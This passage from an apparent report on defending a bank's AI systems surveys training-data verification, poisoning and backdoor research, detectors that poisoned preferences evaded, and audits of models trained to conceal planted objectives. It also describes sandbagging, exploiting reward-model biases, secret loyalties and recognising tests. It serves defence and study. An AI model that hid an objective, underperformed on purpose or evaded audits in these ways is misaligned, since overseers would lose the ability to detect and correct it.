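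Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a procedure that requires less computation. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then makes four checks.

1. It recomputes the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The seed is a hash of all the data plus a random number that the developer chooses. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
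2. It tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. For an example x, memorisation is the average loss on data the model never saw, minus the loss on x. Choi and colleagues found that this usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on x, then fades.
3. It measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
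4. It retrains any suspicious segment from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the reported weights, allowing for hardware differences.

With a sample of 1% of the data, the new seed and memorisation checks take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Retraining one segment would add about 5.6% in the main experiments, which divided the training of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 into 18 segments.

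The procedure caught invented checkpoints and exaggerated claims about how much data the developer had used. Secret additions to the data are harder to catch because the verifier can't test for memorisation of text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the weights moved noticeably further and retraining exposed the addition. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect backdoors.

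Backdoors need very little data. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens (short pieces of text). If the 250 documents in Anthropic's poisoning experiment had 1,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.05% of one segment. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 100 times larger. If the documents caused no visible jump, a verifier who retrained two of the 18 segments at random would have an 11% chance of including the poisoned one.

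The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training. It could in principle cover the training of the bank's reward model, since those labels exist beforehand. The verifier needs to see confidential data and weights, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rival parties could do the retraining in a data centre they both trust.

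### Newer methods

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and records every update to the weights instead of a few checkpoints. The program takes a small mathematical summary of the weights before and after each update, adds a hash of the data, and signs the entry into a chain. It then replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether the declared data produced the recorded change. If a developer slips in extra training between two updates, the summary at the end of one no longer matches the summary at the start of the next.

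For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It reliably detected added data that the method from 2023 missed. The tests spread the tampering evenly over the training run, however. If each update has a 1% chance of replay, the chance of catching a developer who falsifies k updates is

1 − 0.99^k.

The verifier's chance of detecting falsified updates is 63% if there are 100 of them and over 99% if there are 500, but only 1% if there is just one. It is unclear whether one update could plant a lasting backdoor, but a developer who managed it would probably go undetected. The verifier can improve the odds by replaying more updates, which takes more computation.

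Another weakness of the fast version is that the signing program runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. Their stricter version replaces this assumption with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the private data used in it. Such proofs are slow for training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, 200 times smaller than theirs.

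Other researchers save time by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to datasets that an authority has signed, without proving every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These proofs cover how a finished model scores on text the auditor picks, but not the calculations that change the weights during training, so they can't show which data the developer used. *OVIG* (2026) keeps the replay approach and compares gradients, allowing for differences between machines.

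Even a perfect proof of training would not show whether the data were genuine. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which a developer uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a hidden model meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy. They forged the training data and then trained on them exactly as declared. One model scored over 99% on the auditor's test but below 30% on new examples of the same kind. Six of the nine published audit schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

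The attack works when the developer sees the test data before finishing the model. Luck and colleagues therefore have the developer commit to the finished model before the auditor tests it on fresh data. The bank can do much the same without advanced cryptography by asking the supplier for the model's hash before sending any test questions, checking that the delivered model matches the hash, and writing new questions for the next version.

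## Searching reference data for falsified records

A provenance record can show the bank that annotator 17 labelled message 48,213, but only somebody who reads the message can tell whether she chose the right label. Reading every record is too expensive for most datasets, so the bank has to choose which ones to read. It should start with the checks whose results are easiest to interpret. It should use statistical detectors last, because they only rank records by how unusual they are, and a person still has to work out which unusual records are false.

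### Checks on labels and annotators

The first step is to compare the working file with the trusted copy and look for a pattern in any changes. If 300 labels all changed from "fraud report" to "routine question" on the same night, an export error is an unlikely explanation. This comparison won't reveal labels that were already false when the signers approved them, because they will be the same in both files.

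To find those, the bank can draw a random sample and have other people label it again without seeing the original labels, which might sway them. With preference labels, the difficulty is that honest people disagree. Suppose two honest annotators agree on a fraction a of comparisons, and an attacker has flipped a fraction q of the labels in the file. The new labels then match the file at a rate of

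a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = a − q(2a − 1).

If honest annotators agree 80% of the time and the attacker has flipped 5% of the labels, new honest labels will match the existing ones 77% of the time. The bank would need to relabel about 2,000 comparisons to tell 77% from 80% with a 5% risk of error either way. If the attacker has flipped only 0.5%, the match rate is 79.7%, and the bank would need to relabel about 190,000. It would also need to know the honest agreement rate very precisely, which it can only measure on labels it already trusts.

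The bank can also check the annotators by mixing questions with known answers into their ordinary work. A few such questions will catch somebody who clicks at random, but are much less likely to catch somebody who lies about a single topic. If that topic makes up 1% of tasks, the chance that none of 50 randomly chosen check questions is about it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Even if one of them is, a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

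Writing check questions for each topic works better. If honest annotators get 5% of them wrong, an honest annotator would fail three or more of five questions on a topic only about 0.1% of the time, while someone who always lies about that topic would fail all five. Covering 200 topics this way would take 1,000 questions per annotator, so the question bank should concentrate on topics where false labels would do the most harm. It also needs a steady supply of new questions, because annotators who see the same ones repeatedly will learn to recognise them and may warn each other.

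Next, the bank can send the same comparisons to several annotators and check who disagrees with whom, which it should again do by topic. Suppose an annotator judges 2,000 comparisons, 20 of them about fraud, and normally disagrees with her colleagues 20% of the time, as everyone does. If she lies about fraud and disagrees on 18 of those 20, her overall rate rises only to 20.7%, but her rate on fraud is 90%, which chance would almost never produce.

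A looser cutoff of nine or more disagreements in 20 comparisons would flag an honest annotator about 1% of the time. With 100 annotators and 100 topics, there are 10,000 disagreement rates to examine, so it would flag around 100 honest results. Even an extreme result may have an innocent explanation. For example, an annotator who used to investigate fraud may disagree with her colleagues on that topic because she knows more about it.

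Too much agreement is also suspicious. If honest pairs agree on about 160 of every 200 comparisons and two accounts agree on 198, one person may be using both accounts, or two people may be sharing answers. The bank should assign comparisons at random so that people working together are unlikely to form the majority on a comparison and make the honest annotator look like the outlier.

### The limits of reading a sample

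If a fraction p of records are bad, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a collection of 250 million, so the fraction of planted documents, p, is one in a million. Someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of reading at least one of them. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/p documents, or 3 million. At a minute per document, reading them would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. The reader would also have to recognise a planted document as bad, and then find the rest.

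A program can scan the whole collection. If it wrongly flags one honest document in 1,000, it will produce about 250,000 false alarms, too many to check by hand. A developer can instead discard every flagged document and lose only 0.1% of the honest ones, so false alarms matter less than whether the program detects the poisoned documents.

Ordinary quality filters are not designed to detect falsified records. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through filters from an open training pipeline. About 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of those with their natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

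### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each.

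Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

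No model reliably learned the behaviour from 100 documents, but all four sizes did from 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

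Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Their pretraining experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could give a model a secret preference or make it write insecure code. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In another experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic notes in its own account that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or affect code. It adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models.

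These particular documents would also be easier to find than the sampling arithmetic suggests, because a program can recognise random text. Some developers have a model rewrite training documents to improve their data. When Graf and colleagues did this with poisoned documents, the rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural language. Even a filter that missed 100 of the 250 documents could stop the attack, because 100 were too few to work in this study. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant more documents.

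Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. That advantage is small if the defender doesn't know what kind of document to look for.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs designed to make an agent secretly call a tool when it saw a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. As in the 250-document study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this attack needed several times as many.

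*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, and also put the models through the later stages of training. The researchers poisoned the original training text of models that they then turned into agents for running typed commands. They wanted the agent to run a command that would download and start an attacker's program when it saw a trigger. Poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts, compared with 52% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 600-million-parameter model.

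With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only about 10%. With 2,500 poisoned documents instead of 500,000, it was 1.4%. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and another run with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8%, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the 2,500 documents were ten times as many as in the earlier study, and they had a much weaker effect on a more complicated behaviour.

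The results also differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival. After ordinary instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. All these models are far smaller than those at the leading AI companies, so it would be unwise to assume that either trend continues to that size.

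In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception to the rule about numbers. They secretly instructed a model to favour a person, country or religion, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which a program or another model could detect the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. A set with 2,000 of these answers and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect depended on the share of these answers in the set rather than their number.

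General damage to a model also seems to depend on the share of its training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that perplexity on clean text rose as a power of the poisoned fraction. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis of preference training in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

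A likely explanation is that a rare trigger appears only in the poisoned records, so adding clean data doesn't teach the model anything different about it. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, where clean records counteract it. Attacks that need a large share of the data are easier to find by sampling. If a tenth of the records are bad, a random sample of 30 will include at least one bad record about 96% of the time. But in Draganov and colleagues' data, a reader could read a poisoned record and see nothing wrong with it.

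### How statistical detectors work

Many detectors compare records by their *representations*, lists of numbers from inside a neural network, like the features that a reward model uses. Records with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

*Activation clustering* sorts the representations of all the records with one label into groups. Suppose an attacker has added fraud reports that contain a trigger and labelled them "routine question". The bank's classifier can then arrive at that label from either the meaning of the message or the trigger, so the records may form two groups. The bank can read a few records from the smaller group to see what they have in common.

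*Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the representations vary most, and removes the records that lie furthest along it. This works if the poisoned records are distinctive and numerous enough to create that direction. When a fraction ε of the records lie a distance s away from the rest, they increase the variance between the two groups by

ε(1 − ε)s².

Suppose honest records have a variance of 1 in every direction, and s is 6. Poisoning 5% of the records raises the variance in the direction of the poison to about 2.7, which stands out, but poisoning 0.5% raises it to only about 1.2. Real text varies more in some directions than others, for example between topics or languages, so the detector could easily pick a direction where honest records vary a lot and remove some of them.

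*Influence* methods estimate how much each record contributed to a particular answer. The exact way is to retrain the model without the record and see what changes, but repeating this for every record would cost far too much. A cheaper way is to compare gradients. If the model takes a small training step of size η on a record, its loss on the answer changes by approximately

−η × (gradient of the record · gradient of the answer).

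The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Records with the largest totals did the most to make the answer more likely. The bank can use this method when it already has a suspicious answer, such as the assistant telling a customer to wait before freezing her card. Without such an answer to compare the records with, the bank can still group them by their gradients and look for a small group that pushes the model in an unusual direction.

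### Poisoned preferences that passed the detectors

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested several of these ideas on preference data. The experiments used 42,537 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and three language models with about 7 billion parameters. The attacker added a trigger to some of the questions and flipped their labels, so that the model would give harmful answers whenever a question contained the trigger.

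The attacker needed to poison far fewer comparisons after first training a model on clean data and using it to choose the comparisons that most affected training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or about 212. An attacker who picked comparisons at random had to poison 4% to reach 3.43. The best comparisons to poison differed between models, and those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the bank will train loses much of this advantage.

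The researchers then tried to find the poison in datasets where it made up 5% of the comparisons.

| Method | Why it might work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned records lie far out in the main direction of variation | Poisoned and honest records did not separate |
| Grouping by gradient | Poisoned records form small groups of their own | The mostly poisoned groups held only one to five records each |
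| Removing the 10% of records with the highest loss | The model has trouble fitting false labels | Most of the poison remained, however the attacker had chosen it |
| Removing the 10% with the lowest loss | The model fits records with a trigger unusually well | Removed 60% of the poison chosen for its effect on training, but little of the poison chosen in other ways |

Poison should have been easier to find at 5% of the data than in the most efficient attack, which needed only 0.5%. However, the detection methods came mainly from research on image classifiers, and one designed for language might do better. Without a trigger, the attacker had to falsify as much as 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. They therefore recommend checking that nobody has changed the questions, as well as the labels.

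### Newer detectors

Detectors designed for text have not clearly done better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors, one of them from 2025, and a language model acting as a judge. The data contained 100 poisoned and 5,040 honest examples of mathematical problems with answers. The attacker wanted to extract other people's private data from the finished model. With the cutoff set to flag 2% of examples, most versions of these methods found none of the poisoned ones, while flagging 2% at random would have found about two.

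Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which person, country or religion it favoured, but the model still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate at which such filters flagged clean data. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods also failed to remove the preference.

Most of these datasets were especially hard for methods that look for a minority of unusual records, because every answer in them was poisoned. A buyer could face the same problem if one supplier generated the whole dataset. Having another model paraphrase every answer sometimes reduced the effect by more than the "marginal" amount the researchers described. GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 78% of answers without this defence and 24% with it, but its preference for the United Kingdom did not fall.

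*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a more promising method for preference labels, which estimates during training the probability that each label is wrong. In tests, these estimates clearly separated flipped labels from correct ones. However, the researchers flipped the labels to imitate human error, which may depend on features such as an answer's length, and an attacker would have no reason to follow the same pattern. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, notes that most research on poisoned preferences demonstrates attacks and does not study detection systematically.

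The bank should still run detectors, because they can stop careless attackers. The filters that missed Draganov and colleagues' poison caught every poisoned record in an older attack that inserted an odd word. But if a detector finds nothing, the bank has learned little about whether a careful attacker has poisoned the data.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The bank can also train its models in a way that limits the effect of undetected false records. It could divide its labelled messages into 1,000 parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and have the classifiers vote on every new message. A false label affects only the classifier trained on it, so it can change at most one vote per message.

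If 700 classifiers vote "fraud report" and 300 vote "routine question", the lead is 400. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, so an attacker needs 200 changes to produce a tie. The result therefore survives any 199 flipped labels, even if nobody ever finds them. In general, a lead of L votes survives

(L − 1)/2

flipped labels, rounded down. The protection is different for every message, and a vote of 510 to 490 survives only nine.

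The guarantee depends on how the bank assigns records to parts. If it cut the file into equal pieces, an attacker who inserted one record at the top could push other records across every boundary and change all 1,000 classifiers. The bank should calculate each record's part from a hash of the message, so that adding a record doesn't move any others and flipping a label doesn't move its record. Changing a message can move its record to another part and affect two classifiers, so the 700-to-300 result would survive only 99 such changes. If the hash also includes a secret key, the attacker can't deliberately choose labels from different parts, and would need to flip about 223 labels on average to reach 200 parts.

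The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from so little data. If the bank has 300 examples of a rare kind of fraud, about 740 of the 1,000 classifiers will be trained without any, and the vote may be wrong even without an attacker. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who introduced this defence as *deep partition aggregation* in 2020, measured the loss of accuracy on standard image collections. When they divided a set of small colour photographs into 50 parts, accuracy was about 70%, while ordinary networks of the time could exceed 90%. For half of the test pictures, they could guarantee the result against nine added images. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to recognise, they could guarantee it against more than 500.

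Training takes about as much computation as usual, because each of the 1,000 classifiers sees only a thousandth of the data. But the bank has to store all of them and run each one on every message, which takes about 1,000 times as much computation as running one. That may be practical for a small fraud classifier, but not for a large language model. Voting also needs a short list of possible answers. It could decide which of two replies is better, but 1,000 assistants writing their own replies would rarely write the same one.

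Using fewer parts might still help with language models, although the formal guarantee would be weak. If a developer divided its training text among ten models, each would get about 25 of 250 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to plant their backdoor reliably. They did not test dividing the text, so this is an inference from their results. Each of the ten models would be weaker than one trained on all the text, and an attacker who knew about the split could plant ten times as many documents.

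## Testing a finished model for an objective nobody approved

Relabelling, provenance records and voting all require training data that the bank can read. If the bank bought the assistant, the supplier may have deleted the data or may refuse to share it. If the bank trained the assistant itself, it may discover that an insider had been able to edit the training files for a year, and stop trusting them. The model is then the main evidence left, and someone has to determine whether it pursues an objective that nobody approved. Researchers call this an *alignment audit*.

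### Bias, backdoors and loyalty

Suppose the supplier secretly trained the assistant to favour one investment fund. How easily the bank can discover this depends on when the assistant favours that fund.

If the assistant favours the fund in every conversation, the bank can find this general bias with ordinary questions. It could ask the assistant 1,000 times to choose among five similar funds, swapping the names among them. An impartial assistant would choose each name about 20% of the time, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 2.5 percentage points. A share of 30% would stand out, even if the tester didn't already know which fund to suspect.

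If the assistant has a backdoor, it recommends the fund only when a message contains the trigger, so the same 1,000 questions would probably not expose it. The tester can't try every possible trigger, because 10,000 common words can form 10²⁰ five-word phrases.

A secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger or response. The assistant might recommend the fund to one customer, play down another's complaint about it and soften a summary for the regulator. Each answer could look defensible on its own, so the tester has to guess whose interests the assistant serves, in which situations and by what means. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker might use the same poisoning method to plant a backdoor or a loyalty, and that the difference lies in the model's capabilities. A capable enough model could also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

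In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version of such a loyalty. They trained three language models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations of this kind, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

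The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, giving the tester more information each time. No method found anything until the tester knew the politician's name, even when the tester knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. With the name, the best result was 17%. Petri, an open-source program that runs test conversations automatically, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had both the name and the conditions. Even then, the comparison was unclear for the smallest model because its original version also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the conversations.

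To try every plausible combination of person and situation, a tester would need 200,000 conversations for 200 people and 50 situations, at 20 per combination. The bank's task is easier than a government's because few people would profit from corrupting the bank's assistant. The bank can begin with the supplier, the supplier's owners and the funds that pay them.

The loyalty was also harder to plant than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. The loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, and it was still much narrower than the scheming loyalty that worries Banerjee and Aarne most.

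### Blind audits of planted objectives

To measure how well audits work, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known such experiment in March 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and finally not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that its training had never rewarded, which showed that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

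Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective by searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though one team's failure is weak evidence. The work was also slow, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some auditors failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

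Later experiments had mixed results:

- In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent working as the auditor had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.
- In a 2025 exercise on *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on certain tasks, the auditors examined two sandbagging models and three ordinary ones. They classified only one of the five correctly, as Kocher and colleagues report.
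- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

### AuditBench

These experiments involved too few models to show which methods work best. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced 56 models built from Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

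Training planted each behaviour in some models through conversations that demonstrated it, and in others through invented documents that described it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training to conceal its behaviour. The weaker kind taught it answers that kept the behaviour secret, and the stronger also penalised answers that revealed it.

An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the average success rate across all the models. In the "assisted" versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

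| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and can set the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
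| Any of these three, unassisted | The agent writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. Honesty steering often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those faults. The agent left other tools unused. It never tried unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

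How Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. Assisted text completion found more than 80% of behaviours learned from documents but only about 31% of those learned from demonstrations. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

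An attacker with a choice would presumably pick the combination that is hardest to audit, so the lower figures are a better guide for the bank than the average of 58%. The supplier of a real model might use some other method, though.

### Testing against an independent statement of purpose

The bank should start by writing down what the assistant is supposed to do, without consulting any file that an attacker could have changed. The supplier contract, board minutes and promises to customers are better sources than the current system prompt. Testers who have not seen the working policy can then turn this description into questions, and experienced staff can judge the assistant's answers.

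These tests need only access to the chat window, and they work well for behaviour that appears in ordinary answers. In AuditBench, plain conversation uncovered a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

But testers find only the behavior that their scenarios elicit. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, and with its transcripts the agent found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs. The same transcripts helped the agent find a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 runs, compared with 17 without them.

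User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, can suggest scenarios that nobody has thought of. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When the agent tried user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such people. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. User sampling is particularly useful when the training data are gone, because the model can reproduce traces of them.

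### Comparing the model with an earlier version

If the bank has an earlier model that it trusts, it can look for what changed, which researchers call *model diffing*. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The method of Kocher and colleagues runs both models on the same ordinary web text and subtracts one set of scores from the other:

Δ(token, text) = score in the new model − score in the old model.

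At each position, it records the tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes gave higher scores to "cake" even in unrelated text. This would not show in the model's answers, because the word's score was still too low for the model to write it.

On a model with many planted biases, one pass of this method found tokens related to about a third of them, without the researchers specifying what to look for. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the scores for all tokens, which many suppliers don't provide. Both models must also divide text into tokens the same way.

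A simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask another language model to describe the differences in their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, so a customer could use this approach to notice a supplier's unannounced changes. But the approach missed one model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman, because the assumption rarely affected answers to the 1,000 test prompts. A second method in the paper that also compared answers missed it too.

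Other methods look for internal features that exist in only one of the models. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues isolated the features responsible for planted behaviours across ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier versions of their technique had worked poorly when training changed only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to models with different designs, but presents this as a first step that other tests need to confirm.

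Finding a difference doesn't show what caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of new training from those of new text. The researcher examines the old model on the new training data, the new model on the old data, and then the new model on the new data. Features that appear only in the last case probably came from the training. A bank needs the training data to make this comparison.

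The earlier model also has to be clean. If the supplier planted the objective before releasing either version, both will contain it, and subtracting one from the other will hide it. When the supplier has adapted an open model, the bank can download the original from its publisher, check its signature and compare the supplier's version against it.

### Searching the data and the model's internal activity

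Some training data may survive, even if the bank doesn't fully trust it. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 conversations from their poisoned datasets and had a language model rate each one for concern from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. That one was enough to justify a closer look at the dataset, even though the model trained on it passed nearly every test. These numbers are small, however, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, unlike the innocent-looking answers in Draganov and colleagues' attack.

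Auditors with access to the weights can examine the model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about laws regulating AI, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. In ordinary chat, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those topics, and found the behaviour in eight runs. With *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14. Two assisted chat tools, which didn't need the weights, reached 15.

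Among the AuditBench models, internal methods helped only with the easiest group, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with them. One difficulty is that a feature is only a clue. The autoencoder showed features for programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. A human expert might have done better.

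Earlier research found that a linear probe, a simple test of a model's internal activity, could detect some backdoors. Lamerton and Roger think methods that examine internal activity may also work on their loyal models, but they didn't try any.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve these success rates, but for some models there is a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in it, then charges applicants to tell them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

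Call the honestly trained classifier h and the one with the backdoor h′. A test T examines a classifier and answers yes or no. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr(T answers yes on h) − Pr(T answers yes on h′)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The paper proves two results, for testers with different access.

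The first applies to any classifier when the tester can only send it inputs. The attacker adds a program that checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest. If they do, the program changes the output. Otherwise, the classifier works as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two versions differ. The proof therefore assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as the bank already does when it signs its files. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that anyone who can read the weights can easily find the added program.

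The second result holds even if the tester sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. Training these networks starts with drawing random numbers. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks like the correct one but contains a secret pattern, then follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data. To tell the two distributions apart, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For one type of network, this problem is *continuous learning with errors*, which is at least as hard as certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is a statistical problem called *sparse principal component analysis*.

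A perfect record of the training data would not expose this second attack, because the data are genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that the developer prove they were drawn fairly. Choi and colleagues' procedure computes the random seed from a hash of the data, which should also make the attack much harder.

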